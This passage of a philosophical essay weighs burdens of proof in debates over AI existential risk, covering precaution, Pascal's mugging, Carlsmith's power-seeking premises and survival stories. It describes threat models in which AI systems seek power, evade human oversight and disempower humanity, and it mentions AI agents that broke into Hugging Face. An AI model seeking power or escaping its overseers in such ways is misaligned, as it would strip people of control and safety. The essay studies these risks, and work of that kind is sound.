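Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. The harm from wrongly accepting that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus depends on how people use the vaccine. The same confidence might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. Similarly, a university choosing what to study and a parliament considering a ban can use the same estimate of AI risk and still need different amounts of evidence.

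Rudner had tried to block this reply by arguing that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives a more practical reason why scientists can't leave the stakes entirely to others. It concerns inductive risk, the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. To test whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer, researchers compare dosed animals with undosed ones and choose how large a difference counts as an effect. A stricter standard gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Only a better test, such as one with more animals, reduces both kinds of error. The researchers choose the standard before any regulator sees a result. People who test AI models face the same trade-off when they decide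 how much odd behaviour counts as a warning sign.

Douglas later wrote, in a line quoted in *Inductive Risk*, that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". This sounds like Price's conclusion, but Douglas treats the stakes as a reason to risk one error rather than another, not as evidence. She agrees with Hempel that value judgements play no part in determining whether a finding supports a hypothesis.

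The right standard of evidence depends on base rates, meaning how common the thing is to begin with, as well as on how harmful an error would be. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) show this with a theory that engineers developed for detecting signals in noise. A person's starting probability matters for the same reason. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs far stronger evidence to reach the 10% threshold for the ban than someone who starts at 1 in 20, but both already meet the 0.1% threshold for the research.

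### Whether stakes can change what we know

High stakes are a reason to prepare for a catastrophe, but they don't make one more probable. An expensive house is no more likely to burn down than a cheap one, though its owner should insure it for more. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath point out in *Pragmatic Encroachment* that being offered a high-stakes bet on a die landing on six doesn't change the chance of a six. A claimant who argues that extinction is likely because it would be horrible has therefore given no evidence that it is likely. Nor is showing that a claimant's estimate is too high enough to show that preparing would be a waste.

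Fantl and McGrath nevertheless think that stakes can affect whether someone *knows* something, a view called pragmatic encroachment. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026) gives the example of a host who might count as knowing which of two sandwiches contains peanut butter until a guest turns out to have a nut allergy. In a better-known example, by the philosopher Keith DeRose, a man remembers that his bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. When little depends on it, he says he knows the bank will open this Saturday, but he takes this back when an important cheque will bounce if he is wrong. His evidence is the same in both cases. Fantl and McGrath have argued that a person knows something only if their remaining doubt is too small to affect what they should do.

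Others explain the example differently. DeRose thinks that the stakes change what people mean by "know". McGrath, in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, examines a reply on which the man still knows that the bank will open, but the stakes keep this from being a good reason to go home. Defenders of the encroachment view also admit that it has the odd consequence that a careful person with a lot at stake can fail to know something that a less informed person knows.

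If the view is right, a critic who is 99.8% sure that AI will cause no catastrophe may not know it, because the remaining 0.2% is enough to justify the research in the example. She should stop saying that she knows, but her probability of catastrophe would still be 0.2%, and the claimant would be no closer to knowing that a catastrophe is coming. Claimants would have to meet the stricter test too, because someone who demands an expensive ban on the grounds that "we know" AI will kill everyone also has a lot at stake in being right.

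The philosopher Jason Stanley goes further and holds that stakes can also change a person's evidence and probabilities. Fantl and McGrath use the die example against him. Even if Stanley is right, and high stakes leave a critic less than 100% certain of safety, the risk could still be very small.

### Precautions that carry risks of their own

The strongest objection to arguing from high stakes is that precautions can do grave harm too. A long halt to AI development could delay cures for diseases that kill millions. If one country stops, a less careful rival may take the lead. An authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might keep its power forever, which could itself be an existential catastrophe.

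Environmental lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about the precautionary principle. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) describes it as a call for measures against an activity that can lead to a catastrophe for health or the environment, even before scientists have fully established cause and effect. The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that there are many such principles, which differ in the damage, how much anyone must know about it, and the remedy. The most extreme, which he called the catastrophe principle, demands the remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. But the remedy might also lead to a catastrophe, so the same principle counts against it. A milder principle, which says only that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction, avoids this problem.

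In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes strong forms of the principle, which put the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and require regulation even when nobody can show that serious harm is likely. He calls this "literally paralyzing" because both regulating and doing nothing create risks. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he adds that societies focus on very different risks, often because of social influence and peer pressure. The principle can seem to give clear advice to someone who sees only the danger of AI, or only the danger of regulating it.

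The threshold formula can include these harms. Let B be the benefits that a precaution forgoes, and q the probability that the precaution causes some loss M of its own. It is then worth taking when:

p > (C + B + q × M) ÷ (r × L)

Suppose the ban still causes a loss of 100 units, prevents cures and other benefits worth another 200, and has a 2% chance of leading to a permanent tyranny as bad as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Since the catastrophe would be a loss of 10,000 units, the risk of tyranny adds an expected loss of 2% of that, or 200, for a total of 500.

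| Share of the AI risk that the ban removes | Threshold counting only the direct cost | Threshold counting all three costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

Once the harms are included, a ban that removes a tenth of the risk is worth it only if catastrophe is more likely than not, so its supporters need the likely-doom claim. Supporters of a ban that removes nine tenths of the risk need only the serious-risk claim. How well a ban would work can therefore matter as much as the estimated probability of catastrophe. If only careful developers obey the ban, it removes little of the risk. If it hands the lead to reckless rivals, it may increase the risk, and no estimate of the danger could justify a ban that did that.

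There is also a limit to how far high stakes can reduce the evidence needed for action. If tyranny and an AI catastrophe are equally bad, making both worse increases a ban's expected harm as well as its expected benefit. The ban that removes a tenth of the AI risk adds 2 percentage points to the risk of tyranny, so it does more good than harm only if the AI risk is above 20%, however bad the two outcomes are. For the ban that removes nine tenths, the threshold is about 2.2%.

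Critics who warn that regulating AI could cause harm also bear a burden of proof. The 2% chance of tyranny is as speculative as any estimate of AI risk. A critic who demands hard evidence of an AI catastrophe but rejects regulation because tyranny is merely possible is applying Manson's catastrophe principle to regulation instead of AI. Someone who argues that AI's promised cures are too valuable to delay is also letting high stakes lower the evidence needed for action, in this case for going ahead with AI.

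Defenders of precaution have tried to specify when it does not defeat itself. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes. He added that the threats must be realistic. Arguments for halting AI meet the condition about probabilities, but people with incurable diseases care a great deal about the possible gains, and critics deny that the threat is realistic. Jeffrey also cites a proof by the statistician Abraham Wald that, under weak restrictions, following a worst-case rule amounts to adopting the least favourable prior, so someone who uses such a rule because the odds are unknown acts as if the odds were bad.

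Daniel Steel, the philosopher who wrote with Kaivanto, requires consistency, meaning that the version of the precautionary principle used to support a precaution must not also count against it. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough, both banning AI and allowing it fail this test. If the principle requires a credible account of how the harm would happen, people have to compare the accounts of an AI takeover and a lasting tyranny. Safety research passes more easily than a ban because it is harder to describe how research would end in disaster.

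Comparing harms in this way may mean giving up precaution as a separate rule. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. How serious this conflict is depends on a person's other commitments, but someone who would accept a minuscule extra risk of catastrophe in return for a cure for cancer already accepts such a trade-off.

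### Chappell's modest version

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, posted in January 2026, Richard Yetter Chappell, the philosopher who disputed Thorstad's default prior, argues that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures. He starts from the claim that humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, and that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of this within five years. He thinks the stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it, and that even if progress is gradual, people could lose control of their future bit by bit. In his view, we shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of this kind, and a 1% chance within a decade is enough to make one credible. His argument, addressed to people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all, stops well short of a ban and leaves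 open what the precautionary measures should be.

The 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, and the chance of a catastrophe is smaller. If one in ten such arrivals led to catastrophe, the risk would be 0.1%, exactly the threshold for the research in the example. Chappell gives no figure for the chance that arrival leads to catastrophe, and "can't be confident" fits a wide range of figures. That is enough to justify an inquiry, which would partly aim to find the figure, but it would be a poor basis for an expensive precaution.

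One commenter assumes a 25% chance that artificial general intelligence arrives in the next century. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% per decade, which the commenter cuts to a fifth for the coming decade. The commenter still finds the resulting 0.5% chance worth worrying about. At that figure, the chance of an arrival ending in catastrophe would have to be more than 20% for the overall risk to exceed the example's threshold of 0.1%.

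The commenter who thinks that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive soon also argues that precaution would fail even if the 1% estimate were right. They say that companies, universities and governments already work on AI safety, that a blanket ban would be harmful, and that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist. The last point is about r in the formula. If the research removed only one part in 10,000 of the risk, its threshold would rise to 100%, and no risk short of certainty would justify it. But researchers can study how AI systems escape human control before superintelligence exists. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gave them a case to study, although what they learn from it may not apply to much more capable systems.

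## Whether a small probability of an enormous loss is enough

The formula sets no lower limit on the action threshold. In the earlier example, a research programme was worth funding at a risk of 0.1% because a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000 units. Someone who also counts everyone who might live over the next billion years could make that loss a trillion times larger, and the threshold would fall to one in a quadrillion. Nobody can show that an AI catastrophe is less likely than that, so if this reasoning is sound, critics could never meet a burden of proof, while claimants would need hardly any evidence to justify action.

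Philosophers have mostly debated this reasoning in connection with longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is among the most important things people can do now. The exchange between Chappell and Thorstad is about longtermist claims in general. These include the claim that AI seriously threatens humanity's survival, as well as claims about engineered pandemics, the size of future populations and how long humanity could last.

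### Chappell's argument from one credible model

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, whatever the stakes are in the other 99% of cases.

Suppose you are 99% confident in a model of the future on which a safety project saves 10 lives, and give the remaining 1% to a model on which it saves a million. The expected number of lives saved is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,010. Nearly all of that comes from the model you think is wrong. If a critic persuades you to lower that model's probability to 0.1%, the expected number is still about 1,010. The critic would have to lower it to about 1 in 100,000 for the two models to contribute equally.

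Chappell was criticising a 2022 paper in which Thorstad discussed the "time of perils" hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Longtermists need something like this hypothesis. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity would last only about five more centuries on average, so preventing one catastrophe would gain little compared with the millions of years they hope for. Thorstad called the hypothesis probably false and concluded that this may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. Chappell replies that it is a mistake to pick the most probable model and calculate as if it were certain, and that to rule out high stakes, a critic has to show that the most favourable scenario is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so".

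Chappell's rule shifts much of the burden of proof onto the critic. Normally a critic wins the argument by showing that a claim is probably false. Under this rule the critic must also show that the claim's probability is below some limit, and the larger the claimed loss, the lower that limit must be. Evidence for such a limit is scarce. As we saw, a record of a hundred harmless technologies doesn't support a limit much lower than 1 in 100.

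A critic who names a tiny probability can sound absurdly confident. A commenter on Chappell's post, tobycrisford, argued that this impression depends on which question people ask. Someone who gives the time of perils a 10% chance may have to say that humanity, if it survives to the 50th century, has almost no chance of dying out during it, which also sounds overconfident. The commenter later withdrew the objection after working out that the risk could decline slowly enough to avoid absurd figures and still leave an enormous expected future.

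### Thorstad's reply

In December 2025 Thorstad answered on his blog, Reflective Altruism, with *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He had argued that several longtermist claims are implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence for them. The gambit is to reply that the claims still have some non-negligible probability, without directly disputing either point. Besides Chappell, he cites *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), who takes an estimate that the future could contain 10^52 happy people and supposes that it has a 0.01% chance of being right. That still leaves 10^48 expected people, so reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would save 10^28 lives in expectation.

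Thorstad's first complaint is that anyone can name further scenarios with enormous stakes, as critics of Pascal's Wager have long pointed out. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance that God exists makes belief the better bet, because God might reward believers with infinite happiness. The many-gods objection is that other gods are possible too, such as one who damns anyone who believes in a rival, or one who enjoys sending believers to hell and sinners to heaven. Thorstad adds a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He thinks people have to argue about which scenarios are more plausible, because they could go on answering with happier futures and adding up the totals indefinitely.

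Thorstad also points out that probabilities can be as extreme as stakes. The future might hold 10^50 people, but he would give the carols a probability below 1 in 10^100. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis behind the largest estimates combine several claims: that existential risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, that it will drop within a few centuries, that it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for a million or a billion years without exception. He doesn't find it obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 1 in 10^15.

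The carols are a poor comparison in one respect. David Mathers, commenting on Thorstad's post, observes that people want to avoid disasters and will probably keep working to prevent them, whereas almost nobody wants endless carols. A future that people are trying to bring about is more probable than one picked at random. This supports the claim that existential risk will fall. It gives less support to the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, because hardly anyone wants one, though companies are trying very hard to build the capable machines that Häggström's argument starts from.

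Thorstad's remaining objection is that a longtermist project may still look worthwhile after its supporter defends one assumption by saying that it deserves at least a small probability, but not after several such defences. Suppose a project would be a million times as good as the best alternative if four assumptions are all true, and worthless otherwise. Its supporter says that each assumption deserves a probability of at least 1%. Using 1% for one assumption lowers the project's expected value to 10,000 times that of the alternative. Doing so for two lowers it to 100 times, for three makes the project only as good as the alternative, and for all four makes it one hundredth as good.

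That calculation treats the assumptions as independent. If the first has a 1% chance of being true but each of the others is 50% likely given the earlier ones, the project is still 1,250 times better. The result also depends on the size of the starting advantage. Bentham's Bulldog expects to save 10^28 lives, and multiplying that number by 1% fourteen times would still leave one life, although a figure that large also rests on assumptions that need defending.

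### Scenarios that cancel out

In the comments on Thorstad's post, Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. Chappell said he had been explaining how expected value works, and that the 1% was an illustration for readers whose priors are roughly like his. He said he wasn't trying to persuade anyone who thinks the right probability is negligible. Thorstad answered that anyone worth arguing with understands how uncertainty works, and that philosophers should argue about the probabilities themselves.

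Chappell also noted that his original statement made an exception for cases where someone "inverts the high stakes" so that one scenario cancels another. He doesn't find the carols nearly credible enough to do that. When a commenter pressed him on whether a 1% chance really is sufficient, Chappell said that it counts heavily by itself but that other possibilities could outweigh it. The same commenter had argued that those possibilities needn't be mirror images of the original one. An expected value adds up every possible outcome, so many moderate losses could together outweigh one enormous gain.

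The clause has more force against some arguments about AI than in the case of the carols, because the opposite scenario isn't silly. Advanced AI might save humanity from a pandemic or war that would otherwise end it. Chappell himself faults Thorstad for refusing to take seriously the idea that superintelligent AI could make humanity radically safer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI destroys humanity's future and a 1% chance that it rescues that future from something else. A permanent ban on AI would on average achieve nothing, since it would remove both chances. Supporters of the ban need evidence that the danger is more probable than the rescue, and the size of the stakes isn't evidence of that. Research that makes AI safer without delaying it doesn't have this problem, because it reduces the danger but not the chance of rescue.

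Chappell is right that "probably false" isn't a sufficient answer to an argument from expected value. But his rule applies only to scenarios that are already credible, and calling a scenario credible means giving it a non-negligible probability. So the dispute over whose priors are the default remains, however high the stakes.

### Pascal's mugging

If large stakes could make up for any lack of evidence, a stranger could take your money by making a big enough threat. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) presented this as a problem for formal theories of reasoning. In the usual telling, a mugger threatens to torture or kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over some cash. You think he is almost certainly lying, but by that reasoning he can always make up for your doubt by naming a bigger number.

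Yudkowsky's difficulty was that some standard theories do not always make a bigger threat much less likely. They give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is, and a short description can produce a gigantic number. In a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion. Adding one more arrow gives 3^^^3, a tower of 3s raised to the power of 3s that is 7.6 trillion levels high. The mugger can therefore make his threat unimaginably worse while lengthening its description by only one symbol, which lowers its probability only slightly.

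In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger offers a reward instead of making a threat. He has forgotten his gun, so he promises to use magic to give Pascal a vast but finite benefit tomorrow in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger is honest, the mugger only has to promise more than a quadrillion times what the wallet is worth, and Pascal hands it over. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* explains that this change matters because a person could defeat the original mugger by resolving never to give in to threats, but that policy doesn't help against an offer.

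One reply is that the mugger's claim becomes less probable as the stakes he names rise. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Robin Hanson suggested that the number of people in danger should depend little on what a random stranger claims he can do to them. If the probability that the stranger has such power falls at least as fast as the number of victims rises, he gains nothing by naming more of them. Chappell likewise says that he dismisses muggers by giving their claims a vanishingly low probability. Thorstad makes the same kind of judgement about the time of perils, so the two philosophers agree that such judgements are sometimes legitimate but disagree about when.

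Balfour's later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, makes the case harder to dismiss. The mugger, who wants a pint of beer, relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act could affect it, rather than on claims of magic.

### Accepting or ignoring tiny probabilities

Refusing to pay the mugger is much easier than finding a general rule that justifies the refusal. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why with a story about a dying man. God gives him a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ten-year ticket that works with probability 0.999. The man accepts, and the devil offers a hundred years with probability 0.999 × 0.999. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. The man makes 50,000 trades and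 dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

Every theory of how to value gambles has odd implications for tiny chances of enormous gains or losses. On a *reckless* theory, it is better to swap any certain benefit for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. On a *timid* theory, a person should sometimes refuse a trade that barely lowers their chance of a reward, however much larger the reward would become. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

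Expected value theory is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended nearly the same view in 2022 under the name "fanaticism", arguing that the alternatives are worse. But Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every certain finite reward, which leads back to Pascal's Wager. Timid theories also have strange results, since they can make the right choice today depend on what happened in remote parts of the universe that nobody can affect.

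Other writers would ignore probabilities below some cut-off. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000 and the mathematician Émile Borel about 1 in a million. The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) chose a much lower one, 1 in 2 quadrillion. A man who followed Monton's rule would accept roughly the first 35,200 of the devil's trades before refusing. By then his ticket would have almost no chance of paying out.

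Whether a cut-off rules out acting on AI risk depends a good deal on which chance a person compares with it. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, quoted in Thorstad's post, suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. That is well above Monton's cut-off and level with Condorcet's. But divided evenly across the spending, the chance is one in a trillion for a $100 donation. Under Borel's rule, each of ten million donors would therefore ignore a benefit that a government with the same total budget would take seriously.

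Greaves and MacAskill also observe that people wear cycle helmets and seat belts against risks of about one in a million. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* makes the same point. Thorstad replies that such examples involve only ordinary uncertainty about facts. Once a project also depends on radical claims about the future and on disputed theories of ethics, its chance of success could fall below even Monton's cut-off. The comparison with seat belts is also limited because we know the danger of driving from long records of accidents, whereas the figure of 1 in 100,000 for AI spending is a judgement.

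Someone who is unsure whether to ignore tiny probabilities may still have to act on them. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and gives any credence to a reckless theory, has to act recklessly. Bentham's Bulldog drew a similar conclusion and approved of it. Thorstad counts this reasoning as another use of the gambit, applied to an ethical theory instead of a prediction.

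### Karnofsky's correction for unreliable estimates

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different remedy in a 2011 post called *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He was writing about claims that a charity does an astonishing amount of good for very little money. A donor should combine any such estimate with what she already knows about how much good charities usually do, and give the estimate less weight the less reliable it is. If both the prior and the estimate's error follow a bell curve, and the prior is centred on zero, the result is:

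adjusted estimate = estimate × (prior spread)² ÷ ((prior spread)² + (error)²)

The spread and the error are standard deviations, a measure of how far values typically lie from the centre. With a prior spread of 1, the formula gives these results:

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 |

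An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to 1,000 ÷ 1,000,001, or about 0.001, so it moves the donor much less than an estimate of 1 with an error of 1. If a claim's error grows along with its size, as it does when someone makes up a bigger number, exaggerating the claim reduces its effect on the donor. The last two rows show that a large estimate can still count for a lot when good evidence supports it.

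The estimate shrinks so much largely because of the prior's shape. Under a bell curve with a spread of 1, a true value of 1,000 is practically impossible, so no shaky estimate could make it plausible. Someone who thinks a few projects are thousands of times better than the rest should use a prior that gives extreme values more probability, and the estimate would then shrink less. The formula also concerns how much good a project does. It doesn't show that extinction would be a smaller loss, or that AI is unlikely to cause it.

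### The reply that the probability isn't small

Critics often call the whole case for worrying about AI a Pascal's mugging. The programmer Bram Cohen, in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, imagines con artists who pose as aliens in need of help. If everyone paid them, nothing would be left for a real alien, so he would ask for some evidence before paying. He applies the lesson to a prominent kind of warning that AI will "inevitably" bring about armageddon. But a Pascal's mugging relies on a tiny probability, and someone who calls disaster inevitable is claiming that it is certain. An encyclopedia entry on *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misuse the term for any argument that involves high stakes.

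People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe usually answer that the probability isn't small. *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* says that most arguments for reducing the risk are based on the view that disaster is quite plausible and perhaps probable. Someone who puts the risk at 10% or more isn't asking for money because of a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, as Pascal's mugger does.

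The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) points out in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that even a high probability of disaster doesn't fully answer the charge. The chance that a particular action will prevent the disaster is what matters. Suppose astronomers give an asteroid an even chance of destroying the Earth, and a stranger offers to deflect it by concentrating hard in return for your wallet. Accepting would be foolish because he is so unlikely to succeed. Thornley thinks that people who work on AI safety have a large enough chance of making a difference.

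The reply also works only if the claimant has supported the 10%. A mugger could deny that his offer is Pascalian by claiming a 10% chance that he is honest, and Pascal would want to know where that figure came from. Similarly, many critics who call AI risk Pascalian object less to the size of the number than to basing laws on a number with no track record behind it. A claimant can answer them with evidence strong enough to reach 10% from a reasonable prior, but not by using "10%" as shorthand for not knowing.

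But rejecting an unsupported 10% doesn't bring the risk down to the mugger's level. The sceptical forecasters whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied put it at 0.12%. If research could remove a tenth of that risk, it would have about a 1 in 8,300 chance of averting a catastrophe, roughly twelve times Condorcet's cut-off. To dismiss such research as a Pascal's mugging, a critic has to argue either that the risk is far below the sceptics' estimate or that the research would achieve very little.

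An argument goes wrong when the speaker switches between a high probability and a low one. Suppose a campaigner tells a parliamentary committee that AI will probably kill everyone, and asks for the ban from the earlier example, which removed a tenth of the risk and had a threshold of 10%. When a member asks for evidence that catastrophe is probable, the campaigner answers that even a 1% chance would be enough, because every life on Earth is at stake. The member admits that he can't rule out 1%, and she goes back to presenting the ban as the response to a probable catastrophe. But he has accepted only a 1% chance, which is enough to justify the research but not the ban.

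Critics can make the reverse switch. A committee member might say there is no evidence of danger, then respond to the first piece of evidence by saying it doesn't make catastrophe likely. He has replaced a demand for some evidence with a demand for a probability above 50%. If he then votes against the research, he is requiring a probability about 500 times higher than the research's threshold. The committee could prevent both switches by asking each speaker, before anyone discusses the evidence, to name a probability and the precaution they think it justifies.

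## How chains of premises place the burden, and the chance that the argument is wrong

A common way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to split the argument for it into premises, estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply the results. How someone splits the argument affects which side seems to owe an explanation.

### Carlsmith's six premises

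The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the chance that humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. He considers systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from having power over people. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His premises, slightly reworded, are:

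| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
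| Damage: some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also worried that the scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed it with were already concerned about AI.

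Someone who gives every premise a 90% chance gets an overall probability of 53%, only just enough for the likely-doom claim. Someone who gives every premise one chance in three gets 0.14%, close to the median estimate of the sceptical forecasters whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied. Their conclusions differ by a factor of almost 400, though neither person needs an extreme view about any single premise.

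If AI's recent progress has made a reader certain of the premises about feasibility and incentives, and the reader keeps Carlsmith's other figures, the total is about 10%. The rest of the case depends on how AI systems would behave and whether people could stop them.

Commenting on Carlsmith's report in 2023, Thorstad attacked the argument at this point by distinguishing the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will try to get it. The first claim is nearly trivial, since even a toddler or a toad could more easily get what it wants if it controlled more resources. It doesn't follow that the agent is disposed to disempower all of humanity. Some researchers have tried to close this gap by proving mathematically that agents with a wide range of goals would seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to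 such theorems, including those published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015 and by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021.

A later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, partly concedes the point. According to the essay, classic arguments depend heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system has little to lose by trying, while a weaker one has to weigh the chance of failure and might do better by cooperating.

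If Thorstad persuades a reader to cut the damage premise from 65% to 6.5%, the total drops to 0.5%. Even if the other five premises were certain, the total would be only 6.5%. When a catastrophe requires every premise, the claimant has to defend all of them, because a critic needs to undermine only one. But 0.5% is still above the 0.1% threshold for the research programme in the earlier example.

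### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity could survive. They start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these premises must be false, and the three philosophers describe four main ways this could happen:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
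- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy us.
- Oversight: some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They acknowledge that this approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive and can't just criticise arguments for risk. They then raise problems for each survival story. Companies are putting enormous amounts of money and talent into overcoming scientific barriers. A ban would need the agreement of rivals who each want the benefits of AI. Powerful systems may compete with people for scarce resources. Human overseers and off switches sometimes fail.

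But the four stories form much the same chain as Carlsmith's, stated as ways to survive instead of steps toward catastrophe. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the claimant's argument still depends on every one failing. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk by multiplying the chances of failure. If each story has a 50% chance of coming true when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 1 in 10,000.

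A critic who gives each of the four survival stories an even chance is 94% confident of survival, even though she can't say which one will come true. It would be unfair to make her choose one and prove it. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% needs to give each story about an 81% chance, assuming they are equally likely. That is a strong claim about four separate questions, and dividing the argument into survival stories makes this much easier to see.

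The arguments also cover different lengths of time. Carlsmith estimates the risk up to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 5% over 50 years and about 95% over 3,000. Showing that AI is safe for our lifetimes therefore doesn't answer Cappelen and colleagues. Nor can a claimant use their figures as estimates of the risk this century.

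### Soares on how much has to go right

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks survival depends on a chain of conditions, while any one of several failures would be enough to cause ruin. For humanity to survive, governments and rival companies have to leave enough time for a careful project, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation that builds the AI has to recognise a real solution and use it. If each condition had an independent 50% chance, the chance of survival would be 12.5%. Soares puts the probability of ruin above 90% within our lifetimes.

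On this account, a critic has to defend every condition for survival, while the claimant only needs to show that one will probably fail. Soares admits that the conditions aren't independent. A civilisation competent enough to meet one would probably be good at meeting the others, so adding more conditions can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He also says that a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation. In his simple model, he assumes that failing to align AI leads to ruin, whereas Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that serious damage would grow into humanity's disempowerment.

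Engineers similarly distinguish systems that fail when any part fails from systems that fail only when every part does. How safeguards combine depends on how they work, not on how someone describes them. If human overseers can stop a misaligned system, oversight can prevent a catastrophe even when alignment fails. But if alignment research helps only when a company has the time and the will to use it, that safeguard fails if the company lacks either. Someone who says that survival requires ten things to go right should explain why no smaller set would be enough, and someone who relies on several safeguards should explain why they won't all fail for the same reason.

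### Many possible scenarios

Carlsmith's chain of premises leads to one kind of disaster, so even if one premise is false, AI could still cause a catastrophe in another way. He added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that didn't quite fit the chain, but left out other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using AI to gain power for themselves.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, try to cover every way AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. They classify these events by who intended to kill: nobody, states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or AI systems themselves. They illustrate each category with a story. In the one where nobody intends any deaths, robots gain legal rights and take over most jobs and political offices. Solar panels then replace farms because machines don't eat,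 and most of the remaining people starve.

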